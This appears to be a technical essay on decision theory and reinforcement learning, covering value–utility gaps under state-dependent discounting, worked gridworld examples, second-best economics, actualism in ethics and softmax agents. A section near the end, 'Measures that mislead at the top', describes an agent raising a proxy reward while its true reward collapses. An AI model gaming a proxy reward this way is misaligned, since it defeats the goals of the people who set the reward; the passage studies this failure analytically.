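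Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the problem is finite and the discounts on the matrix's diagonal are below 1, there is still a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained goals lack this guarantee. Optimal behaviour in an MDP can therefore be this orderly without continuity. But the agent would be very rigid. Two real actions seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the second number would seldom affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which permit no trade-offs may be uncommon.

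### Dynamic consistency and memory

Aversion to risk can also conflict with dynamic consistency. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it got, which guarantees a total of 1. But once it has received a 1, no uncertainty remains. If the agent looks only at the future, it now prefers to abandon the plan and take another 1.

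The agent may be irrational. Or the first reward may still matter to it, because the plan made sense only as protection against what might have happened. In that case the state was incomplete, and adding the first reward to it removes the conflict. But this defence can make dynamic consistency hard to refute, since a modeller can always explain an apparent change of mind by adding more history to the state. It is therefore more useful to ask how much history the state needs.

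For some goals, one extra number is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock" to the state, which is a rescaled running total of past rewards. They then ask which goals about the agent's total discounted reward an ordinary reward with a fixed discount can express. The goal must be an expected utility, and it must satisfy an axiom they call *fixed discount indifference*. In terms of a utility function f, shrinking every total x by the factor γ must shrink its utility, measured from f(0), by a single factor α:

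f(γx) − f(0) = α[f(x) − f(0)]

Suppose x is the distance above or below a target, and the agent wants to end up as close to the target as possible, so f(x) = −|x|. The condition holds with α = γ. Now suppose the agent only wants to finish more than 1 unit above the target, so f(x) is 1 if x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, shrinking x from 2 to 1.8 leaves f at 1, but shrinking x from 1.05 to 0.945 reduces f from 1 to 0. No single α fits both cases, so no reward with a fixed discount can express this goal, even with the stock in the state.

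This result doesn't solve the problem with the fixed-γ model of the cliff, because it starts from rewards that already share one discount. But it does show that an agent can sometimes plan for goals that no reward function can express. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and have no discounting, the algorithms of Ávila Pires and colleagues can plan for one such goal, which is to have no chance of a negative total reward. This goal violates independence, because mixing any two options with a guaranteed loss makes them equally unacceptable.

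Other preferences depend on the past in more complicated ways, such as through habits or changing wealth. Pitis's 2019 paper gives a general method for them, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of future policies. He warns that this can produce uncountably many states even when the environment has only a few. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest record of the past that supports a recursion in problems with a fixed end date. Two histories can share a state only if they end in the same physical state, each future plan is equally good after either one, and they remain equivalent after any further step they have in common.

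Haskell also assumes dynamic consistency, but in a different form. If one plan is at least as good as another in every state that might come next, it must be at least as good now. Unlike Pitis, he doesn't require the agent to average utilities across those states, so the agent can have attitudes to risk that independence rules out. His recursion therefore need not reduce to a reward plus a discounted expectation.

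## How far apart are value and utility for a suboptimal policy?

The optimizing MDP matches utility exactly when the agent behaves optimally, or departs from the optimal policy only at the first step. For other policies, Pitis proves a formula for the *value–utility gap*, which is a policy's utility minus its value, so a positive gap means value is too low. He does not apply the formula to the cliff, so the worked examples below are not his, but they use the rewards and discounts from his supplement, with γ = 0.9 except where noted.

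### Deriving the gap

Pitis derives the formula by subtracting matrix equations from one another, but it is easier to follow one step at a time. Suppose that in state s the policy takes action a, which leads to state s′. If the agent behaved optimally from s′ onward, value and utility would both equal U*(s, a). If it doesn't, each falls below that figure by a discounted share of what the agent loses later:

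V(s) = U*(s, a) − γ E[V*(s′) − V(s′)]

U(s) = U*(s, a) − Γ E[U*(s′) − U(s′)]

Here Γ is short for Γ(s, a). The first bracket is the regret at s′. The second is the loss of utility at s′, and because V* and U* are equal, it is the regret minus the gap. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

gap(s) = (γ − Γ) E[regret(s′)] + Γ E[gap(s′)]

This has the same form as a Bellman equation, with the first term in place of the reward and Γ as the discount. Each step of the policy contributes the mismatch between the two discounts times the regret that follows, and the total gap is the discounted sum of these contributions.

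Pitis's formula gives the total for every state at once:

**u** = **v** − (I − ΓT)⁻¹(Γ − γI)T(**v*** − **v**)

The lists **u**, **v** and **v*** hold the utility, value and optimal value of each state. T is a table of the policy's transition probabilities, Γ is now a table with each state's discount on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity, a table that leaves any list unchanged. The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

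- **v*** − **v** is the regret in each state.
- T averages that regret over the states that might come next.
- Γ − γI multiplies it by the mismatch between the true discount and the fixed one.
- (I − ΓT)⁻¹ adds up the results over all future visits.

The last factor equals the infinite sum I + ΓT + (ΓT)² + …, in which each term covers one step further into the future. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) similarly defines an agent's total reward by weighting each reward by the product of all the discounts before it. The contributions to the gap have the same weights. If Γ is always 0.5, for example, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2.

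*Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler mismatch, in which the rewards stay the same and only the fixed discount changes. This is common in practice. In simulated robot-control tasks, researchers often train with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but evaluate the agent over 1,000 steps without discounting. The paper's formula has the same structure as Pitis's, but the mismatch multiplies the entire value of what follows. For the pump on high, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.09 × 10 × 1,000 = 900 to the value, even though the policy is optimal. The optimizing MDP avoids this error because its rewards already correct for the mismatch along the optimal policy, so the mismatch matters only in proportion to regret.

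### Staying on one path forever

A walker that never jumps has a value of −30 on the high path, where the optimal value is 70, and −20 on the middle path, where the optimal value is 80. Its regret is therefore 100 on both paths, but the gaps are very different:

| | High path | Middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 100 | 100 |
| Mismatch, γ − Γ | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.875 = 0.025 |
| Contribution per step | 40 | 2.5 |
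| Sum of the weights, 1 / (1 − Γ) | 2 | 8 |
| Gap | 80 | 20 |

Adding the gaps to the values gives the true utilities of 50 and 0. On the high path, the mismatch is 16 times as large but the weights add up to a quarter as much, so the gap is four times as large.

The derivation also shows how regret relates to the loss of utility. Let ℓ(s) be the loss from a single action, V*(s) − U*(s, a). Subtracting the first two equations of the derivation from V*(s) gives

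regret(s) = ℓ(s) + γ E[regret(s′)]

utility loss(s) = ℓ(s) + Γ E[utility loss(s′)]

So regret and utility loss are sums of the same one-step losses with different weights. This is why the walker's regret is 100 on both paths, but its utility loss is 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle one. The formula for regret as a weighted sum is a standard result called the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002.

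Pitis notes that the gap is a linear function of regret, and takes this to support the natural hypothesis that agents tend to be better off as their value rises. The support is weak because the linear function changes with the policy. The walker loses 0.2 units of utility per unit of regret on the high path and 0.8 in the middle. Pitis also stresses that the formula does not remove preference reversals.

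### When value is too high

Regret, transition probabilities and weights are never negative, so the sign of the gap depends only on the mismatch. If no action the policy might take has a Γ above γ, value never exceeds utility, which makes it a pessimistic estimate. For the cliff with γ = 0.9, this holds for every policy. An extreme case is White's method of marking the end of a task by giving the final step a discount of 0. Nothing after that step affects utility, but in an MDP with a fixed γ, any mistakes the agent makes in its next task still lower value.

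If Γ is above γ, value is higher than utility. With γ = 0.5, the value of staying in the middle forever is 60, although its utility is 0. The regret is only 20, the mismatch is 0.5 − 0.875 = −0.375, and the weights still add up to 8, so the gap is −0.375 × 20 × 8 = −60. If a policy takes some actions with Γ above γ and others with Γ below it, the errors can partly cancel.

When every Γ is below 1, a modeller can guarantee pessimism by setting γ to at least the largest Γ. The agent's value is then a lower bound on its utility, but with a high γ it can be far below the utility. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying high forever is −930, while its utility is 50. A lower bound also doesn't ensure the right ranking, as the two paths show.

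When some Γ exceeds 1, no permitted γ is high enough to guarantee pessimism. According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), researchers often infer discounts above 1 when people would rather get an unpleasant task over with than put it off.

On the modified cliff, where trying to stay on the high path has a discount of 1.2 and an even chance of a slip, the optimal plan has a utility of 182.5. Suppose the walker stays in the middle forever after slipping, instead of going down. The utility X of this plan satisfies

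X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 0)

so X = 62.5. In the optimizing MDP, the reward for trying to stay is 182.5 − 0.9 × (0.5 × 182.5 + 0.5 × 80) = 64.375, and the value Y of the plan satisfies

Y = 64.375 + 0.9 × (0.5Y − 0.5 × 20)

so Y is about 100.7. Value is too high by 38. Going straight down from the high path has a utility of 70 and also a value of 70, because its only mistake is the first jump. Ranking by value thus puts the plan worth 62.5 ahead of the plan worth 70.

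### An agent that can make only one jump

Suppose a walker on the high path of the original cliff has a bad knee that will survive only one jump. The walker cannot reach the low path, so it must choose whether and when to jump to the middle path, where it would then stay. It knows all the rewards and can calculate the value of every available plan.

| Steps waited before the jump | Utility | Value |
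|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −20 |
| 1 | 24 | −21 |
| 2 | 37 | −21.9 |
| 3 | 43.5 | −22.7 |
| 4 | 46.8 | −23.4 |
| Never | 50 | −30 |

Ranking the plans by value gives the exact reverse of ranking them by utility, so the available plan with the highest value in the MDP has the lowest utility. If the walker chooses that plan, it jumps at once and loses 52 units of utility, the same as the agent that had not discovered the second jump, even though the walker has made no error in calculation.

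Waiting n steps before jumping has a utility of 50 − 52 × 0.5ⁿ, which rises with n, and a value of −30 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls. Changing γ would not make the value rise with n, because in every optimizing MDP for this cliff, jumping after n steps has a value 10γⁿ higher than never jumping. Jumping at once therefore always has the highest value. As with the two plans compared earlier, the order by value is the reverse of the order by utility for any jump discount above 0.25.

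The one-step losses show why the ranking is wrong. Jumping from the high path is optimal, so it loses nothing, and jumping at once delays the first loss by a step, which reduces regret from 100 to 90. But it also moves all later losses to the middle path, where they fade much more slowly, so the loss of utility increases from 20 to 72. The first jump is only worth taking because of the second, which this walker can't make.

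### An agent that makes random mistakes

Another walker knows the optimal policy, but each time it should jump, it stays put by mistake with probability ε. Once it reaches the low path, it makes no more mistakes.

These mistakes are chance events that the walker does not choose, so its utility is an average over what might happen. From the middle path, its utility and value are

Uₘ = (1 − ε) × 80 + ε × 0.875Uₘ

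Vₘ = (1 − ε) × 80 + ε × (−2 + 0.9Vₘ)

and from the high path they are

Uₕ = (1 − ε)(−2 + 0.9Uₘ) + ε(25 + 0.5Uₕ)

Vₕ = (1 − ε)(−2 + 0.9Vₘ) + ε(−3 + 0.9Vₕ)

Solving these for a walker that starts high gives:

| Probability of a mistake | Utility | Value | Regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 58.0 | 53.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 46.7 | 0.2 | 69.8 | 46.5 |
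| 1 | 50 | −30 | 100 | 80 |

For a fairly reliable walker, value is very close to utility. A single mistake causes no gap between them in this example, so the gap depends on the chance of making at least two. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to less than 0.001. It shrinks this quickly only because γ equals the discount for jumping. With γ = 0.5, the value at ε = 0.1 is 68.4, and the gap is still small but about five times as large as with γ = 0.9.

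For an unreliable walker, value is close to useless as a guide to utility. As ε falls from 1 to 0.9, value rises from −30 to 0.2, while utility falls from 50 to 46.7. Utility falls because a walker that always stays put remains on the pleasant high path, while one that occasionally jumps gets stranded in the middle for about ten steps on average. This result depends on the pattern of mistakes. Pitis (2026) proves that, with all discounts below 1, a "softmax" agent, which makes more harmful mistakes less often, never does worse as it becomes more accurate.

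### How large can the gap become?

Pitis doesn't give a numerical limit, but one follows from his formula when every Γ is below 1. Let D be the largest regret in any state the agent might reach, and let Γmax be the largest discount. The loss from a single action is the regret now minus γ times the expected regret at the next step. Neither regret exceeds D, so the loss cannot be larger than (1 + γ)D. The weights on successive losses are at most 1, Γmax, Γmax² and so on, which add up to 1 / (1 − Γmax). Therefore

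utility loss ≤ D × (1 + γ) / (1 − Γmax)

For the cliff, both γ and Γmax are 0.9, so the factor is 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. The bound therefore allows a policy with a regret of 1 in value to have a loss of 19 in utility.

The bound is much too cautious, because it adds the two regrets when one is subtracted from the other. Regret is never negative, so the loss from a single action is at most D, which reduces the factor to 10. The equation for the gap allows a further improvement. If Γmax is at least γ, each step can make value too high by at most (Γmax − γ)D, and these errors add up to at most (Γmax − γ)D / (1 − Γmax). Adding D itself gives

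utility loss ≤ D × (1 − γ) / (1 − Γmax)

For the cliff, this factor is 1, so the walker never loses more utility than its largest regret. The factor is also 1 if Γmax is below γ, because value is then pessimistic.

The pump example shows that the improved bound is the best possible. Suppose the owner's true discount is 0.99 but the modeller builds an optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9. Running the pump on high forever has a utility and a value of 1,000. Running it on low forever loses 4 per step, which adds up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 in value and 4 / 0.01 = 400 in utility. The utility loss is therefore 10 times the value loss, which equals the ratio (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.99).

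The same pump shows why D has to cover every state or stage the agent might reach, not just the start. Suppose the controller runs the pump on high for 50 steps and on low forever after. Its regret at the start is 40 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.2, which is negligible beside an optimal value of 1,000 because the fixed discount gives little weight to a mistake that comes so late. But the owner loses 400 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 242, in utility, which is nearly a quarter of what was achievable. A modeller who measured regret only at the start would wrongly conclude that this controller was almost perfect.

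If some Γ exceeds 1, the bound no longer applies, and the sum of the weights is finite only if the discounts are low enough over the long run. Economists call this kind of condition *eventual discounting*. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) finds that the condition is more likely to fail when discounts are high on average, vary widely or stay high for long periods.

An agent's mistakes can also make the condition fail. Pitis (2026) describes a problem with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The optimal policy is always to take the safe action, for a utility of 20. Now suppose the agent takes the risky action by mistake with probability p. Its average discount is 0.5 + 1.5p, which reaches 1 when p is one third. In the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9, the rewards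 are 2 for the safe action and −3 for the risky one, so

U = (10 − 35p) / (0.5 − 1.5p)

V = 20 − 50p

| Probability of a mistake | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 5 |
| 0.33 | −310 | 3.5 |

The value is slightly lower than the utility for a careful agent and far higher for a careless one, and the gap grows without limit as p approaches one third. Looking only at the optimal policy would not reveal this, because that policy never takes the risky action.

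Horizon continuity excludes these preferences, because an agent that always took the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step. Pitis's 2026 proof implies that if the axiom holds in a finite problem and utilities vary enough across policies, the sum of the weights has the same upper limit for every stationary policy. The gap between value and utility must then vanish as regret approaches zero in every state, even if some discounts exceed 1. But the limit can be very large, so an agent may have to be extremely close to optimal before its value reliably measures its utility.

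## Is an agent always better off closer to the optimum?

The cliff example has already shown exceptions to Pitis's natural hypothesis that agents tend to be better off as their value rises. An agent can also get closer to the optimum by copying more of the optimal policy's actions, but this can leave it worse off even when every reward and discount is right. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have each found a version of this problem.

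### A shortest path that earns less

Cliff Walking, a gridworld whose setting resembles Pitis's example, comes from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The software version in Gymnasium has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the shortest route, which goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, totals −13. A detour along the top row totals −17.

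The agent learns by trial and error. On 90% of its moves it takes the action it currently rates best, and on the other 10% it picks one of the four directions at random, so that it keeps exploring. Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in how they update the ratings. After taking action a in state s, earning R and arriving in s′, each one moves its rating Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target:

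Q-learning: R + γ × (the highest rating of any action in s′)

Sarsa: R + γ × (the rating of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Here γ is 1. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will make no more random moves, and Sarsa as if the agent will keep behaving as it does now.

Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the cliff edge, but while both agents are still exploring, it scores lower per trip than Sarsa, which learns the longer way round. At each step, an agent has a 2.5% chance of making a random move in any particular direction. An agent on the edge route can step off the cliff from the start square or from any of the ten squares above the cliff, so its chance of falling on one attempt is roughly 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24%. That is about one fall for every three completed trips, which loses the agent more than 30 points per trip. The detour loses 4 extra points,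 and an agent on the top row would have to make at least three downward moves to fall.

If the exploration rate gradually shrinks to zero, both algorithms reach the optimal policy. If the rate stays at 10%, the edge route is a bad plan for the agent, though it would be a good one for an agent that made no random moves.

The rewards here are sound. Their total shows that the Sarsa agent does better, so more value does mean more utility. The mistake is to rate actions on the assumption that perfect behaviour will follow. The optimizing MDP builds that assumption into its rewards, so adding them up can repeat the mistake instead of exposing it.

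### Second best

A similar problem arises in economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something stops one of the conditions for efficiency from holding, the other conditions are "in general, no longer desirable", even where a government could still meet them. In a simple model, one such condition is that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Many economists had assumed that if this rule was right for the whole economy, it was also right to apply it in one market at a time. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), Lipsey and Lancaster's result seems to have shocked the profession.

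Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, works through a small case. An economy has the resources to make 100 units in total of three goods, X, Y and Z, which cost the same to produce and matter equally to consumers. Y carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove. The simple rule says to leave Z untaxed. But the best tax on Z is 4.6%, and if Z already has a tax of anything up to 9.6%, abolishing it lowers welfare. Taking the utility of each good to be the cube root of its quantity reproduces these figures, and gives the following consumption:

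| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 10% tax on Y | 34.9 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 10% tax on Y, 4.6% tax on Z | 35.7 | 30.9 | 33.4 |

The tax on Y drives consumers toward X and Z. A small tax on Z sends some of them back to Y. It also distorts the choice between X and Z, but the benefit outweighs this harm for rates up to 4.6%.

Following the simple rule does little harm in this example, although Lipsey warns that it can be seriously harmful. The gain from taxing Z is worth less than 0.04% of the economy's resources. Even with a 100% tax on Y, which raises the best tax on Z to 26.1%, the gain is only about 1%. The theorem shows that following the rule can make things worse, but not by how much.

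The economist Y.-K. Ng defends the simple rule for policymakers who know very little. Suppose the best policy for Z is equally likely to be a 5% tax or a 5% subsidy, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best policy in percentage points. Leaving Z alone loses 25 for certain. A 5% tax loses either nothing or 100, or 50 on average. If welfare falls faster the farther a policy is from the best one, a guess in either direction can lose more than it can gain.

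Lipsey replies that real economies already contain many taxes and monopolies, so by the same reasoning policymakers should leave everything as it is. If Z's tax is now 10% and the best tax is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the safest choice is to keep it at 10%. He also points out that welfare cannot keep falling faster and faster, because then a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce a whole community's welfare to zero. The first reply is less decisive than it looks, because under both it and the argument it answers, an ignorant policymaker should aim for the middle of the range of possibilities. They differ over whether the middle is the textbook ideal or the present situation. Neither gives a reason to think a step toward the ideal is an improvement in itself.

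Lipsey and Lancaster's proof is mathematical and doesn't have to be about markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the model from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of abstract moral principles. Similarly, if an agent has several bad habits, correcting one of them can make things worse while the others remain.

### What one could do and what one will do

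Moral philosophers have an example in which a single fixed flaw spoils the best plan. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she accepts and doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but she won't if she accepts.

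The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Smith in 1978 and sets out the two main answers. *Possibilists* hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions she can perform. *Actualists*, including Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, hold that she ought to decline, because declining would in fact lead to a better outcome than accepting would.

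Actualists can object that if she accepts, as possibilists say she should, the result is the worst of the three. Possibilists would still tell her to accept however terrible that result was, even if the student's life depended on it. A friend who knew her well would surely advise her to decline. The possibilist answer also seems odd outside morality. The philosopher Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flier whose best plan is to buy a ticket and board the plane, but who would not board it. It is hard to believe she should buy the ticket anyway.

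Possibilists reply that a bad character should not excuse anyone from a duty. If Procrastinate's laziness makes it right to decline, she escapes an obligation just because she would fail to meet it. Possibilists can still account for the student's interests by distinguishing two duties. Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if she won't write it. Fred Feldman compares the friend's advice to instructing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, one should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

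Actualism has its own logical difficulty. It implies that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that she ought to accept and write the review, since accepting and writing it is better than declining, but she cannot do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's answer, which is that she ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, the duty to decline would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought. In a passage in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate an option from which options to compare, and say that the right comparison depends on the question, so "Should she accept?" and "Should she accept and write the review?" call for different comparisons.

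Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an option. Procrastinate can accept today and then write the review next week, but no intention she forms today will make her write it. Smith came to think that a moral principle should assess only the actions an agent could bring about by wanting to now, since advice about other actions has no practical use. Under that restriction, accepting and writing the review is not one of Procrastinate's options today.

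The two sides disagree about what Procrastinate is obliged to do, but they agree about what would happen if she accepted, which is what matters for an agent's utility. Utility in Pitis's sense takes her future laziness into account, as an actualist would. The optimizing MDP's reward instead values her acceptance according to the review she could write.

In practice, her future conduct may not be settled, and *Probabilism* offers a third answer for that case. The natural calculation is to weigh the outcomes by their chances. Suppose that accepting and writing a first-rate review is worth 10, declining and leaving the job to a second-rate reviewer is worth 5, and accepting but never writing the review is worth 0. Accepting is then better only if the chance that she will write the review is above one half. An agent whose chance of writing it rises from 10% to 40% has become more reliable, but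 should still decline.

### Becoming less incoherent

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have studied the same question for degrees of belief. A person's degrees of belief are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Few people manage this for all their beliefs, so it matters whether being less incoherent is an improvement even when some incoherence remains.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. The pair costs $1.20 and always returns $1, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. If she gave each a 55% chance instead, she would lose only 10 cents. This is a good argument for approximate coherence, because she loses less as she gets closer to coherence, even if she never fully reaches it.

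Accuracy is more complicated. A common penalty adds up the squared distances between each degree of belief and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't:

| Belief in rain / no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% / 55% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Moving from 60/60 toward 50/50 reduces the penalty whatever the weather, because it brings the forecaster's beliefs closer to both possible truths. On a graph with one belief on each axis, all coherent pairs lie on a straight line, as do both truths. Moving directly toward the nearest point on that line brings the beliefs closer to every point on it. De Bona and Staffel show that, for suitable pairs of measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

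Other ways of becoming more coherent don't guarantee better accuracy. A forecaster who moves from 60/60 (60% for rain and 60% for no rain) to 20/80 becomes perfectly coherent, but if it rains, her penalty more than doubles. Moving to 50/50 guarantees a lower penalty but isn't always the best change. If the true chance of rain is 60%, 60/40 has an expected penalty of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for 50/50. Someone who doubts the worth of approximate coherence can fairly say that the guaranteed improvement came from the direction of the change, and that reducing incoherence doesn't by itself guarantee better accuracy.

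### A case where less noise never hurts

A *softmax* agent can always change in one direction without becoming worse off. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is its rating of the action and β sets its precision. When β is close to 0, differences in rating hardly affect its choice, and when β is large, it nearly always takes the action it rates best. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the size of β is meaningful only relative to the rewards.

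Pitis's 2026 theorem, that with all discounts below 1 the agent's true return never falls as β rises, has a short proof. A softmax agent of this kind behaves as if it were maximizing J + wH, where J is its true return, H is the discounted total of the randomness in its choices (measured by entropy) and w = 1/β is the weight it gives to randomness. Take a precise agent with weight w₁ and a noisier one with a higher weight w₂. Each agent's policy is the best one for its own weight, so

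J₁ + w₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + w₁H₂

J₂ + w₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + w₂H₁

Adding these and cancelling gives (w₂ − w₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the noisier agent's choices are at least as random as the precise agent's. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ w₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the precise agent does at least as well as the noisier one.

For the original cliff, with the true rewards and discounts, a softmax walker that starts on the high path earns about 46 when β is close to zero, 58 when β is 0.05, and close to the optimum of 70 when β is large. Pitis also gives an upper limit on the agent's shortfall from the optimum, which for two actions is 0.69 / (β(1 − Γmax)). At β = 0.05 the limit is 139, while the actual shortfall is 12. At β = 1 the limit falls to 7.

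This theorem is the best support available for the natural hypothesis that an agent is better off closer to the optimum, but it holds only under several conditions. The proof requires each agent's policy to be the best one for its own weight, so the agent has to allow for its own future noise, as Sarsa does. The proof doesn't cover an agent that rates actions by Q-learning and then chooses among them noisily. The theorem also compares only policies along this one path from noisy to precise, so it doesn't rank two arbitrary policies by how close they are to the optimum.

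Above all, the agent must plan with the right rewards and variable discounts. If it plans in the optimizing MDP instead, the theorem guarantees only that its *value* never falls, and its utility can rise or fall. For example, the walker with the bad knee can make only one jump. With softmax choice in the optimizing MDP at γ = 0.9, its value rises from −23.4 to −20 as β goes from near zero to very large, while its utility falls from 35 to −2.

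The restriction to discounts below 1 matters too. Pitis shows this with the earlier single-state problem, whose safe action has R = 10 and Γ = 0.5 and whose risky one has R = −25 and Γ = 2. A softmax agent never rules out the risky action completely, and the value V that it plans with includes the bonus for randomness. V has to satisfy

exp(β(10 − 0.5V)) + exp(β(V − 25)) = 1

where the first term is the probability of the safe action and the second is the probability of the risky one. If β is too low, the left side is above 1 for every V, and the equation has no solution. The lowest β that works makes the two terms exactly two thirds and one third, which gives β = ln(27/4) / 5, or about 0.382. Pitis calls this a minimum rationality threshold.

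| β | Chance of the risky action | Value used in planning | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.385 | 28.7% | 21.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 22.6% | 21.3 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 20.0 | 19.9 |

Just above the threshold, the agent's planning value is higher than the best achievable return of 20, even though its true return is below zero, because the planning value includes a bonus for randomness. Horizon continuity excludes this problem and also removes the threshold.

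### Measures that mislead at the top

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In reinforcement learning, the usual worry is a *proxy*, a reward function that only approximates the true one. Increasing the proxy reward may also increase the true reward at first, but past some point the agent gains proxy reward by exploiting the differences between the two.

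*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent moves among three states and its performance is its average reward per step. The "common state" has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance of success. Leaving it takes the agent to the "instrumental goal", which has a reward of −1 per step but gives access to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

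Suppose the terminal reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. The proxy is correct except that it assigns the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Proxy average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving toward the terminal goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

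An agent that moves from the first policy to the second increases both its proxy reward and its true reward. If it then moves to the third, its proxy reward rises almost fivefold, but its true reward drops to the lowest possible level. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any proxy that mixes a fixed share of a state's long-run value, however small, into that state's reward, as long as the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

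Such mixing can easily arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes them, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the short sequences of events they are shown. If they also consider where each sequence leads, the method can credit the present state with rewards that come later. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited data comparing single steps, the method can learn the long-run value itself and treat it as the reward.

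The optimizing MDP also includes future value in its rewards, but it subtracts the discounted value of the next state, so an agent cannot collect the same future benefit repeatedly by standing still. This makes it exactly right at the optimum, where the proxy is least accurate. Its errors appear further from the optimum, among policies that make repeated mistakes.

With a Goodhart-type proxy, a weak agent may do reasonably well and a stronger one may do terribly. In the optimizing MDP, by contrast, an agent strong enough to find the optimal policy is safe, while one that improves its value without getting near the optimum is at risk. But a limited agent can only reach the best policy available to it. If that policy is far below the optimum, pursuing value as hard as possible can mislead the agent in the optimizing MDP just as it does with a bad proxy.

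## What did Simon, Tversky and Kahneman establish about human choice?

Pitis's worry about suboptimal policies matters only if real agents follow them. His only evidence that people do is two citations, one to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and one to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Simon argued that people can't do the calculations that an optimal choice requires. Tversky and Kahneman ran experiments in which people's choices changed with the wording of the question. These findings are quite different, and only some of them bear on Pitis's worry.

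### The limits on a human chooser

Economists in the 1950s usually reasoned about an "economic man" who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing him with "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in 1957 as shorthand for this proposal.

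Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), names three main limits on rational choice: people don't know all their alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and can't calculate the consequences of each choice. It adds that people often lack a consistent utility function for comparing very different outcomes. The first three limits keep people from finding the best choice, but this fourth one makes it unclear what "best" would mean.

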